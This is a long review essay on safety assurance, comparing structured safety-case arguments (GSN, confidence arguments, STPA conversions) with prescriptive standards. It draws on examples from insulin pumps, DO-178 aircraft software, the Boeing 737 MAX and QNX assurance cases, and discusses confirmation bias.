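They solved this by writing two arguments. The risk argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and everything in it must belong to the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the risk argument. Small black squares on the GSN diagram, called assurance claim points, mark where the two connect. A reader can then follow how the pump avoids an overdose without working through the engineers' qualifications, and can look those up if in doubt.

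A claim point can concern a piece of context, a step of reasoning or an item of evidence. For the pump, these correspond to why the list of hazards is complete, why the controls are enough, and why the tests are good evidence. A hazard log often leaves these things unexplained.

The hazard list appears in the argument as context. Hawkins argues that it is complete because qualified people followed a clearly defined and rigorous process and others reviewed the result thoroughly. A list could meet all these conditions and still omit a hazard. Hawkins's own list at first omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard known from earlier pumps, and Hawkins adds it only when checking the argument for weaknesses. The corrected list still omits electric shock, one of the five hazards in the earlier example by Hawkins and colleagues. This is hardly a mistake, since both examples are simplified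 and neither pump exists, but a reader of the newer diagram could not tell that an entry might be missing. Comparing the log with the FDA's list of causes, or with accident reports for similar pumps, would probably give better grounds for confidence than a description of the process.

Hawkins supplements the process with a separate operational argument about how people use and maintain the system. This argument includes a procedure for users to report new hazards. It also uses training records and audits to support the assumption that people use the pump as the guide describes. The developers can write this argument before the pump goes on sale, but much of the evidence will not exist until patients are using the pump.

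Whether a control is sufficient is a matter of reasoning. For each step in that reasoning, Hawkins and colleagues want the confidence argument to justify the step, identify what remains uncertain and explain why the uncertainty is tolerable. The uncertainty may be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would hold even if the step were wrong. For example, the pump has no information about exercise. Contrary evidence is easy to find, since people with diabetes go running. The team might answer that an alarm will sound if blood sugar gets too low, but a patient who is deeply asleep may not wake. If neither defence works, the remedies Hawkins and colleagues suggest include changing the design, limiting the conditions of use and gathering more evidence. In this case, the team would need to return to the design.

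Evidence has to be both trustworthy and appropriate. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which software testing can fail to support a claim. The test cases may not cover the safety requirement, or the testers may depart from the procedure, accidentally test the wrong version of the software, or misunderstand what a correct result would be. For the dropout test to be trustworthy, the software tested must, among other things, be the version that goes into the pumps. Whether the test is appropriate depends mainly on the simulated patient. If the patient's blood sugar never falls faster than 0.2 mmol/L a minute, the test cannot show whether the formula's assumption is wrong, because the simulator is built on the same assumption.

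It is hard to know where to stop asking such questions. Hawkins and colleagues consider whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document for the pump in their example. They reply that nobody has reported such faults in the program, and that tests on the pump would reveal an error in the document. Somebody could also ask for reasons to trust the confidence argument itself. Hawkins and colleagues think the effort spent on a doubt should reflect the risk it carries, and they accept that defending every step of a large safety case may be impractical. They report from preliminary experience that separating the confidence argument from the risk argument made both clearer and the risk argument smaller, but they give no measurements.

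### Converting hazard analyses into arguments

Building a branch like the one above by hand is slow, and much of it repeats the hazard analysis. Several researchers have therefore developed patterns, which are reusable argument structures with blanks for each system's details.

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, cover fault trees and FMEA as well as STPA. They were dissatisfied with arguments that cite an entire fault tree as a single piece of evidence, because a reader cannot see how the developers dealt with any particular cause. Their pattern includes a claim that the developers have dealt with the unwanted event at the top of the fault tree and, for each of the more probable minimal cut sets, a claim that they have eliminated that combination of events. For FMEA the corresponding claims are about serious failure modes, and for STPA they are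 about unsafe control actions and the associated hazards. Each of these claims has three more under it: that the developers identified the right requirement, changed the design to meet it and verified the change.

Gleirscher and Carlan apply only the fault tree and FMEA parts of the pattern to their example, a controller for train doors. One unwanted event is a train departing with its doors open. A cut set for this event is a faulty optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors, and the response is to fit more robust sensors. They also gave an early version of the pattern to 18 master's students, who worked in groups of three on the train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Four of the six groups could use it directly to turn their analyses into arguments. This suggests that people with some training can follow the pattern, but it does not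 show that the students' arguments were good. Gleirscher and Carlan say that whether the evidence is adequate is outside the scope of their work.

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, focus on STPA and also use train doors as their example. Each list that the analysis produces becomes a context element, and each item on the list becomes a claim. One of their three hazards is a door closing on somebody in the doorway. Below it is the unsafe control action in which the controller fails to command the door to open when a person or object is in the way, followed by possible causes, such as a controller whose process model does not account for the person or a sensor that fails to detect anyone. Each cause leads to one or more requirements. For the process model, the controller must command the door to open if it is partly open and someone is in the doorway.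 The branch ends with a claim that the engineers have implemented and verified this requirement correctly and completely. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani leave this claim unsupported because verification is not part of STPA. They show that STPA results fit into GSN, but they do not extend a branch to a test result.

*A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024) adapts this pattern so that a program can fill it in. Engineers carry out STPA inside a computer model of the system, and the program converts the results into an argument with six levels: losses, hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and mitigations. Every level also includes assumptions, such as that the analysts have found all the unsafe control actions. Each assumption needs a justification, usually a task such as having colleagues review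 the list. Further checks highlight assumptions without a justification, reviews that haven't been done and empty lists.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues use the example of a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. In one loss scenario, the system's designers have assumed that pilots react faster than they do, so the warning comes too late. The researchers generated an argument from this analysis, deleted some entries to show that the checks would detect the gaps, and tracked how many of the assumptions had a satisfactory justification. The example is simplified and unfinished. It shows that the program works, but not that using it on a real project would produce a safer system or a sounder argument.

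### How far the conversions reconcile the two sides

These methods remove one possible reason for choosing between hazard analysis and structured argument. A team that has finished an STPA can turn it into an argument without starting again, and a program can do much of the conversion.

The team also gains traceability, which is useful on a large system. Suppose the pump's maker switches to a sensor that takes a reading every ten minutes instead of every five. An engineer could follow the links from the sensor to the outdated-reading scenario, and from there to the constraint, the formula and the test, to see which need rechecking. However, Ahlbrecht and colleagues' program can draw these links only because the STPA model already contains them. Leveson could fairly reply that well-kept STPA records would provide the same traceability without an argument.

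The argument mainly adds assumptions and the reasons for accepting them to those records, and the conversions are weakest here. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's diagrams assume that identifying and elaborating the scenarios mitigates the unsafe control action. Taken literally, this is false, since a team can identify a danger and do nothing about it. The diagrams also assume that verifying the listed requirements deals with every cause. The same step failed for the pump's formula, where the software could pass its test and still give an overdose. GSN does not require support for an assumption, so the diagrams leave some of the most doubtful steps in the argument undefended. Ahlbrecht and colleagues improve on this by asking for a justification each time. But an engineer decides whether the justification is good enough and sets a marker in the model, and the program can check only the marker.

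Anything the analysts missed will also be missing from the argument. If the pump's team never considered a correction given when blood sugar is high but falling fast, the generated argument will have no claim about it. If every other claim had evidence, the program would give no warning, because it can detect an empty list but not an incomplete one. Ahlbrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a generated argument may be wrong or insufficient and that automation can create a false sense of confidence. The size of these arguments may also make omissions harder to notice. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani expect their door controller, which has 13 unsafe control actions, to need dozens of diagrams. A reviewer who has to check them all may have little time to think about what is missing.

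Dividing an argument into branches can also hide the connections between them. The pump's design change, which reduces the insulin given during a dropout, supports the claim about hypoglycaemia but weakens the one about hyperglycaemia. Two engineers could each complete one of these branches without finding a problem. An author can add a claim that the design balances the two risks reasonably, but none of the three patterns requires such a claim.

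Branches may also depend on the same piece of equipment or the same person. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) was prompted by a real case in which engineers discovered, after a safety case had been issued, that some of their test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, and the diagram did not show which tests those were. Hobbs and colleagues built an argument for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. They recorded who had produced and approved each piece of evidence and when, and estimated their confidence in various parts of the argument. One fictional reviewer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. When a program treated all of that reviewer's approvals as doubtful, confidence in the top claim fell by about two thirds, because that reviewer had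 approved nearly all the verification reports. The exact figure depends on the confidence estimates, which Hobbs and colleagues regard only as starting points.

They found it tedious to add these details by hand and suggested drawing them from a company's document control system. For the insulin pump, such records could show that the branches on low and high blood sugar rely on the same simulated patient, but not that a smaller dose makes one hazard less likely and the other more likely. Somebody who knows what insulin does has to consider the two branches together to see that.

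## Whether a prescribed process can do without an argument

Defenders of safety cases reply to Leveson that the prescribed process she prefers already depends on an unwritten argument.

### The reasons behind a standard

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) describes all certification as examining an argument that evidence about a system justifies claims about its safety. A company that submits a safety case supplies this argument itself. When a company follows a standard instead, regulations generally set the claims, and the standard lists the evidence, such as test results and records of reviews. The committee that wrote the standard presumably debated why this evidence would be enough, but committees don't usually record that debate.

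Rushby's main example is DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software. All 66 of its objectives applied to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 applied even to software whose failure would have only minor effects. Under one objective for the most critical software, engineers had to derive tests from the requirements, and these tests had to exercise the branches of the code thoroughly. Rushby finds two purposes for this objective besides the obvious one of good testing. Tests based on the requirements will reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so engineers have to write detailed requirements. The objective also exposes code that the tests never reach, which is dangerous because it might run in unforeseen circumstances. A company could use a different method if it met the intent of the objective, but the guidelines did not state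 that intent. The company might therefore choose a method that tested the code equally well and lose the other two benefits without noticing.

There is a larger gap in the reasoning between correctness and failure rates. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be so rare that engineers often aim for about one in a billion flight hours. DO-178B sets objectives for correctness, meaning that the code does what its requirements specify, and it sets more objectives for more critical software. Rushby reports that few people have studied why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. He favours an answer from other researchers, who treat software as possibly perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Extra evidence then raises the probability that the software is perfect. The first version of the guidelines dates from 1982,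 so the industry seems to have relied on them for many years before anyone offered this explanation.

Researchers have since tried to reconstruct the argument behind the current version, DO-178C. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, tried to uncover the assurance case implicit in the guidelines, and Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, worked through the part on reviewing software requirements. Two of the objectives in that part are clearly meant to ensure that the software requirements correctly include everything the wider system needs and nothing else. Rushby had to work out what the other five were for. He reads some of them, such as the objective that requirements should be verifiable, as reasons for trusting the two main checks. His interpretation is plausible, but he made it afterwards. Committee members may have had other reasons, or may have agreed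 on an objective without agreeing why it mattered.

### How far the reply goes

In the experience of Tracy White, who took part in the 2014 email exchange with Leveson, engineers used to prescribed tasks would argue that a system was safe because they had done *x*, *y* and *z*. White objected that this did not explain why these tasks were enough for that project. Wilkinson likewise points out that whoever writes a prescriptive rule is in effect promising safety to those who follow it, and that this promise is as hard to prove as a safety case.

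The reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that completing a process can justify confidence by itself. If nobody could explain why the tasks were enough, finishing them would be weak evidence that an insulin pump was safe. But the reply does not settle who should write down the reasons or who should judge them. Suppose a standard required every pump to pass a free-flow test with the pump 50 centimetres above the point where the insulin enters the body. The standards committee could explain once, for all manufacturers, that it chose this height because of how people wear their pumps. The maker of an ordinary belt-worn pump might then have nothing to add, but the maker of a pump that nurses hang from a drip stand would need to notice that the test did not cover that use.

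Rae argued on the list that even with prescription, somebody has to ask whether the rules suit the system, and that prescriptive regulation has no mechanism for recording the answer. He therefore thought that safety cases ought to be better than prescription if done properly, but he doubted that any industry except perhaps rail did them properly. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everybody drives at 50.

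Rushby proposes that the aircraft guidelines state the intent of each objective and, ideally, include a full argument that the required evidence achieves stated safety goals. The committee would write this argument, so developers would need to produce their own safety cases only if they wanted to depart from the guidelines or their product was unusual.

Rushby also points out that standards contain a great deal of accumulated experience and that a whole community of engineers checks and maintains them, whereas a safety case may have only its own authors and reviewers. He thinks DO-178B worked well partly because airliners are much alike and change slowly, and because a few experienced companies build their systems. He suspects that a single standard would suit medical devices less well because they vary so much. A standard that fits a product badly can demand too much work in some areas and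 too little in others. If nobody has written the argument down, the shortfall may go unnoticed, and a regulator can approve the product because the evidence meets the standard.

### Leveson's answer

Leveson answered in 2014 mainly by questioning whether engineers and regulators could assess the reasons a company gives. She worried that regulators were setting goals before engineers had techniques to tell whether a design met them. She wrote that better reviewing would not help if the methods of analysis were inadequate.

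Leveson had just finished studying a new air traffic control standard, which she did not name. Agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written it together, and a very long list of people had checked it. The standard set goals and gave the supporting analysis in an appendix. Leveson called this analysis "dangerously incomplete" and reported that her team had easily found important missing cases. The analysts had used fault trees and similar diagrams on the assumption that only component failures cause accidents, and had failed to identify even those failures correctly. In her view, they had invented their probabilities, especially those for human behaviour.

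This is only Leveson's account, but if it is accurate, it supports her claim that engineers were setting goals on the basis of poor analysis. It is also a problem for prescription, because a committee of experts missed obvious cases despite going through the kind of collective process that is supposed to make a standard trustworthy. A committee choosing which tasks to prescribe could make the same mistakes. Leveson could find the gaps because the committee had published its analysis. If it had published only a list of required tasks, she would have had much less to criticise.

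Leveson also objected that no regulator can be an expert on every kind of argument a company might submit, and she included herself among the many people who could not do the job well. A European regulator had told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted companies' probabilistic arguments that the systems would meet their targets. When she asked how they could know whether the results were even reasonable, he had no answer.

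But a regulator who does not understand a design will also struggle to judge a hazard analysis of it. A prescribed process mainly makes it easier to check that the company did the work. Chambers, the engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, thought this a very coarse check. He wrote that one often cannot tell from immaculate records whether a review was effective. Leveson's point about missing methods is harder to answer. If nobody can estimate how often patients will forget an earlier dose of insulin, no argument can show that the rate is acceptable. Prescribing a hazard analysis doesn't supply the estimate either, but it at least ensures that somebody looks for ways to protect a forgetful patient.

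### Rules for products

Tom Maibaum, Alan Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada also want prescription, but of a different kind. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), they compare software with civil engineering. The Canadian standard for concrete buildings specifies how to calculate the forces on a footing, which simplifying assumptions engineers may make about a thin concrete shell, and a minimum concrete strength of 20 megapascals after 28 days. Anyone with the right equipment can check that strength, and experiments have confirmed the theory behind the rules.

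Rules like these suit normal design, in which engineers use established methods on a familiar type of product. Maibaum and colleagues complain that software engineers have avoided developing a culture of normal design and that safety cases help them keep avoiding it. If every company chooses its own evidence and argument, regulators see hundreds of one-off cases and have little chance to build up expertise. Templates might help, though probably not enough. There is also no objective, repeatable way to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Maibaum and colleagues do like safety cases as a way to structure an argument.

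Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, differ from Leveson in wanting standards to prescribe properties of the product. They think a good process makes a good product more likely but should be irrelevant to a certifier. Their model is the certification of a baby walker, in which testers carry out precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. They admit that this is difficult for software, because software engineering has very few accepted measures of product quality and most of its standards are based on anecdote.

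A product standard for insulin pumps could include the simulated dropout test described earlier, with a fixed starting level, rate of fall and pass mark. Any laboratory could run it, and every manufacturer would face the same test. But the test misses the case in which the pump gives a correction dose while blood sugar is high and falling fast. If regulators relied on it alone, the same fault could go undetected in every company's pump. Once somebody found the fault, a single amendment to the standard could correct them all. The standard for concrete structures can leave out most of its reasons because engineers can look them up in textbooks. Dosing software has no comparable body of tested theory, so a committee writing rules for it would have to explain more of its reasons.

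### Rae's summary and a railway project

Rae sorted the complaints made on the email list into six concerns and noted what affected each.

| Concern | Rae's comment |
|---|---|
| With goals alone, engineers may neglect good design principles or safety processes. | It depends on what prescription accompanies the safety case and whether the regulator can spot bad practice. |
| With goals alone, effort may shift from good design to calculating how safe the system is. | It depends on how the industry sets goals and shows that it has met them. |
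| An explicit argument may increase confirmation bias and make good review harder. | If true, it applies to every kind of safety case. The participants disagree about the science. |
| A safety case is no substitute for competent review, and makes tough, adversarial review more necessary. | Rae thinks all safety assurance needs strong review. He takes Leveson to believe that strong prescription reduces the effort. |
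| An explicit argument may help when engineers have some freedom in applying a standard, because they must justify their choices. | It applies when a safety case accompanies a prescribed process, but not when there are only goals or when the rules dictate the design. |
| Custom and culture may matter more than the form of regulation. | Safety cases often arrive with sweeping reforms, which makes their own effect hard to isolate. |

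Leveson replied only to the fourth, saying that the effort of reviewing was not her major concern. The fifth describes a middle position that neither side had much reason to reject. Even MIL-STD-882E leaves people to justify many choices of task and technique.

The rail authority for Chambers's railway project required his company to follow European railway standards that were highly prescriptive about engineering process, with stricter demands for more critical functions. The standards also prescribed a safety case. The authority assigned some hazards to the project and set the level of risk it would tolerate. The engineers derived safety requirements from their hazard analysis, and meeting those requirements became the goal. Chambers asked Leveson what distinguished a goal-based regime from a prescriptive one, since his project seemed to be both.

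He found the safety case useful as a check on a project that had employed 50 people over three years, with staff coming and going. The rail authority was also pleased with the safety case. But a record of work planned and done is close to the *x*, *y* and *z* that White complained about, and Leveson had some reason to call it a final report. The project shows that a prescribed process, a hazard log and a document called a safety case can work together. It is weaker evidence about structured argument, because Chambers's outline has no step explaining why the work was sufficient.

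### Submarines without safety cases

Leveson's best example of safety without safety cases is SUBSAFE, the programme that the US Navy set up after it lost the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963. She ranks its safety record among the best of any industry. Wilkinson replies that the comparison is of little use to the offshore oil industry. One organisation runs the submarines, which belong to a few classes. Offshore installations include floating drilling rigs, fixed steel platforms and ships that process and store oil, and many companies operate them. Even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He concludes that the Navy can prescribe in detail because its fleet varies so little.

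SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can achieve an outstanding record without a safety case for each vessel, but it can't establish that prescription was responsible. Chambers, who admired the programme, attributed its success to the organisation's culture and people. Wilkinson's reply explains why detailed rules would be hard to write for oil platforms, but does not show that safety cases work better there.

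Insulin pumps fall between the two. They all deliver the same drug and share its main dangers, so rules about dosing errors could apply to every pump. But different companies make them, and a rule written for a pump with a long tube may not apply to one worn directly on the skin. Pump wearers also live far less regulated lives than submarine crews.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Leveson also pointed to civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records of any industry and in her view relies on prescription. Ladkin thought that the documents aircraft makers submit to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already amounted to a safety case. In principle, he wrote, a manufacturer could choose its own evidence for meeting a goal negotiated with the regulator, but in practice it had to supply at least the equivalent of what earlier successful applicants had. Ladkin considered these safety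 cases pretty good overall, though arguably poor on software.

Five years later, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which responded to a steep angle by moving the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

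*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, describes how Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser to its limit by mistake. Boeing rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement and correct it. It also assumed that if the movement was continuous, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly.

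Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which in flight would set off other warnings at the same time. In both crashes a sensor gave a false high reading. The pilots' control column shook to warn of a stall, and they received alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but they noticed the automatic movements after several repetitions, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the motor too, but the flight data suggest that it was later switched on again, and MCAS then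 acted again. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts on the pilots.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, notes that Boeing had increased the maximum movement MCAS could command to 2.5 degrees during development, and that a "major" rating did not require the company to analyse the failure more rigorously (quoted in AirInsight). In summarising its own review, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount by which it could move the stabiliser.

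STPA's supporters reply that the prescribed method of assessment was at fault. Rodrigo Rose, whose thesis Leveson supervised at MIT, examined both accidents in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024). He quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the single sensor "met all certification requirements", given Boeing's mistaken assumptions and its incomplete review of the warnings. Rose argues that the standards gave engineers no systematic way to discover assumptions they did not know they were making. Boeing had recorded its assumption that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but not its assumption that a false MCAS activation would produce continuous movement. MCAS instead moved the stabiliser, stopped, and could start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Rose also criticises the standards for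 assuming that crews follow documented procedures, and for giving little guidance on accidents without failures or on repeated actions that influence one another.

In the thesis, Rose then applied STPA to the same systems and found that it helped to test assumptions about pilots and identify new ones. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project in which specialists from the FAA, NASA and international and foreign aviation bodies learned the method. More than two-thirds of those who answered thought STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. Their opinion was informed, but they already knew what had gone wrong, and some had missed part of the discussion of the accidents. Thomas had also co-written the STPA handbook. STPA would plausibly have done better, because it requires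 analysts to ask what a controller does when its feedback is wrong, but neither source shows what a team using it would have found before the crashes.

A written safety argument might have helped. To argue that pilots would follow the runaway procedure, someone at Boeing would have had to explain why an MCAS fault would look like a runaway, and might have noticed that it would not. In a confidence argument, Boeing would also have had to justify a simulator test that left out the other warnings. But Boeing did write down several of its assumptions about pilots, and neither the company nor the FAA saw that they were wrong. Boeing could have repeated those assumptions in a well-organised argument diagram.

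The accidents don't refute Leveson's preference for prescription, because she can recommend that regulators prescribe a better method, but they do make Rushby's point more pressing. Experts once considered Boeing's method adequate too, and a regulator who replaces it with STPA needs reasons for thinking STPA will be enough. Someone has to write those reasons down so that others can tell when they no longer apply.

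### What neither can prove

Boeing's list of hazards included an unwanted MCAS activation, but its analysis omitted the circumstances in which pilots would have to deal with one. Even a complete list of hazards would therefore not have been enough. Rushby describes the general problem, which is that assurance must consider every circumstance a system will meet and everything that could go wrong. There may be infinitely many such possibilities to consider with limited time and money, so assurance cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

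A finished hazard analysis lists the hazards the analysts found, but nobody has a complete list to check it against. An argument can include the claim that the list is complete, which at least gives reviewers something to challenge. Rushby mentions a safety argument that covers an aircraft in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, and that must also assume there are no other modes. The argument for the insulin pump depends on the same assumption if it covers background insulin, meal and correction doses, and priming. A reviewer might ask what the pump does while it installs a software update, but if no reviewer thinks of that, the diagram will still look complete.

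Diagrams may even make such gaps harder to see. Matthew Squair, an Australian engineer on the email list, had changed his mind about safety cases several times before deciding against them, partly because of "omission neglect", the tendency to overlook what a presentation leaves out. He cited experiments from the 1970s and later in which the structure of a fault tree produced this effect, and he saw no reason why GSN would not produce it too. That was an extrapolation. The experiments bear more directly on hazard analysis, which uses fault trees, than on safety cases, and they give no reason to prefer one to the other.

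Evidence of completeness has to come from elsewhere. A second team could analyse the pump without seeing the first team's results. If it found nothing new, confidence should rise, though less so if both teams had the same training and held the same beliefs about the product. A second team at Moerdijk, for instance, would probably have shared the mistaken belief about the catalyst. Complaints and accident reports from earlier pumps can reveal dangers that no analyst imagined, but they are least helpful for new features.

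Squair wanted people to treat a safety case as a hypothesis and challenge it with independent methods and evidence before accepting it. He would trust one more if reviewers with no stake in its success examined it ruthlessly, and more still if its authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. A team with that task would have good reason to look for cases like the patient's evening run, though it could miss one that exists.

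## Whether arguing for safety biases the search for danger

Leveson's complaint is that engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe have a reason not to look for trouble.

### How the bias would work

A safety case author starts from a claim such as "the pump is adequately safe for routine use" and looks for material to support it. The author includes a test that the pump passed. A few complaints about unexplained low blood sugar fit nowhere in the diagram, so the author explains them away or never asks the service department whether there were any. Even an honest author can do this. The reviewer then sees only supporting evidence, with no sign that the complaints are missing. Leveson says that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. She also worries, in Rae's restatement, that a regulator who ought to act as an adversary slips into the mindset of the people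 presenting the evidence.

Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, demonstrates the habit with a game he describes in episode 421 of the podcast *Embedded*. He shows people the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to find the rule behind it by proposing further numbers. They try 12, 14 and 16, learn that all three fit, and wrongly conclude that the rule is even numbers. After trying 18, 20 and 22, they suggest adding two, which is also wrong. Some groups get past 40 before somebody proposes 137, just to be difficult, and learns that it fits too. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the last. The players keep trying numbers that fit their own theory, and with a rule this broad such numbers can never prove them wrong. A pump team that simulated radio dropouts only while the patient's blood sugar was steady would be making much the same mistake.

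A hazard analyst starts instead by asking how the system could cause a loss. Finding a new way for the pump to deliver an overdose is a success for the analyst, but it is a problem for someone finishing a safety case, because the argument no longer holds and somebody may have to change the pump.

### Whether a required process escapes the bias

In 2014 Leveson went further and wrote that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. She argued that engineers do not select what to tell the regulator and that the process does not involve ignoring negative evidence.

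She has a point about selection. If a contract requires a hazard analysis of every subsystem, the company cannot quietly leave out one that went badly. Whoever wrote the requirement probably had no stake in this pump, and may have written it because an earlier product hurt someone.

But most of the tasks still require engineers' judgement, from rating how likely free flow is to deciding when an STPA is finished. Leveson and Thomas themselves reported that engineers dismissed plausible hazards. Testing can be biased too, since software testers tend to pick inputs that show a program working rather than inputs that might break it.

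Chambers agreed with Leveson that confirmation bias is a natural human failing, but thought it affected every form of regulation. Under any regime, he wrote, a developer can choose the facts that back its statements to the regulator. He asked her how prescription would make the bias less likely, and whether she could give a real example. She replied with the claim about required processes, gave no example and left the discussion, saying that her time and tolerance for email lists had run out.

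Her claim is too strong as stated, but a prescribed hazard analysis does at least require people to look for hazards, whereas an instruction to argue for safety does not. Neither of them had evidence on how much difference this makes when the same engineers do the looking under the same deadline.

### Ladkin's objection to the term

Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, doubted that the term "confirmation bias" applied at all. He uses it to mean that someone acts on a belief, sees the world seem to bear it out, and believes it more for that reason alone. His example is a vicar who often cycles downhill to church with poor brakes, towards a road where few drivers keep to the speed limit. The vicar has never collided with a car, so he carries on. Ladkin called himself a "confirmation bias fundamentalist" and wanted to keep the term for cases like this.

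Even this narrow meaning covers much of Leveson's complaint. Hobbs's players believed the rule involved even numbers, acted on that belief, got encouraging answers and became more confident. A team goes through the same steps when it believes its pump can cope with dropouts and so tests only mild ones.

Ladkin is more persuasive about reviewers. As he understood Leveson's worry, a reader given hundreds of pages by people with better mathematics can accept their conclusion that the system is acceptably safe only by something close to an act of faith. He agreed that accepting a case because of the work that went into it would be a bias, though he would have called it something else. But he saw no reason why it should be worse with safety cases. Assessors in civil aviation also read long documents full of argument and evidence, and he knew companies that submitted the same case for the same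 equipment under both prescriptive and safety-case regimes. He worked closely with up to a dozen professional assessors and had noticed no difference in how they approached cases under the two regimes. This is one person's impression of colleagues he respects, and such a bias is hard to see from outside, but it is still a fair challenge to the view that prescriptive regulation prevents bias in reviewers.

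Ladkin did see a different bias, one caused by regulation. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets companies reuse old software as "proven in use" if they have adequate documentation that dangerous faults are unlikely. Most people do not know what counts as adequate, so assessors come under pressure to accept too little. He proposed spelling out the evidence required, which Leveson would have little reason to oppose.

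He also suggested that one can hardly accuse people of bias if they turn out to be right. Jones (2014) disagreed in the same thread, writing that all turkeys that trust the farmer are suffering from confirmation bias, including the one that gets a pardon. Jones's view is more useful for safety engineering, because a company that skips the search for hazards and happens to build a safe pump may well skip it again on the next one.

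### Hobbs's experiment and six assurance cases

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested experimentally whether the notation used for a safety argument influences the argument's structure. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he cited this work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, and gave the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft as a warning of what such bias can lead to. The cautious wording is appropriate because an experiment that compares notations cannot show whether engineers who write no argument at all would find more dangers. A difference in structure also does not show that engineers missed a hazard.

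QNX makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices, among other things, and produced six assurance cases for it between 2010 and 2016. (An assurance case is a safety case whose top claim need not be about safety.) Each case presented its argument twice, in GSN for the auditors and as a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to claims, for QNX's engineers. The auditors accepted all six.

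For the 2018 certificate, QNX reversed its approach and used a method called eliminative argumentation. Engineers recorded every reason they could think of to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them, and then tried to eliminate those reasons. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They could fix some at once, but others took longer, and QNX had to send the certification body thirteen requests to fix these later.

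One of the problems concerned a rule that programmers had to run an automatic check on every change to the code and publish the results for reviewers. When Hobbs and his colleagues had asked whether people followed this rule, the programmers said yes, and a random audit supported that answer. When they asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when somebody hadn't followed it, some programmers said it had bothered them for a while that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the new version did not always come with new results. They hadn't reported this because it had never seemed serious enough.

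Hobbs suspects that GSN was to blame, but the Bayesian networks allowed engineers to express doubt, and six cases built with them had also missed the problems. The 2018 case still used GSN, with additions for recording doubts, so the question engineers had to answer seems to have mattered more than the notation. But the account comes from the company itself, and there was no comparison group. Engineers reviewing a product for the seventh time might have found some of these faults whatever they were asked.

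The auditors approved six safety cases without noticing the gaps, which could lend some support to Leveson's view. But the gaps came to light through another safety argument, written with a different aim.

Experiments could test the disagreement more directly. Rae, in the message to which Leveson was replying, asked whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and how far one can prime a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe. He mentioned a dispute in management research whose opponents had designed the crucial experiment together, and thought safety engineers might try the same. Neither Hobbs's experiment nor the QNX cases settle Rae's questions.

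### Hawkins's challenges

Hawkins makes the search for problems part of writing the argument. The writer of the argument extends it one level at a time, for instance by adding claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection to the pump's risk argument. Before adding the next level, the writer looks for reasons why any claim, piece of context or item of evidence might be wrong, decides how to deal with each reason and makes the necessary changes. People from outside the team review the case at intervals, and once the pump is in use somebody keeps watching for evidence against the case.

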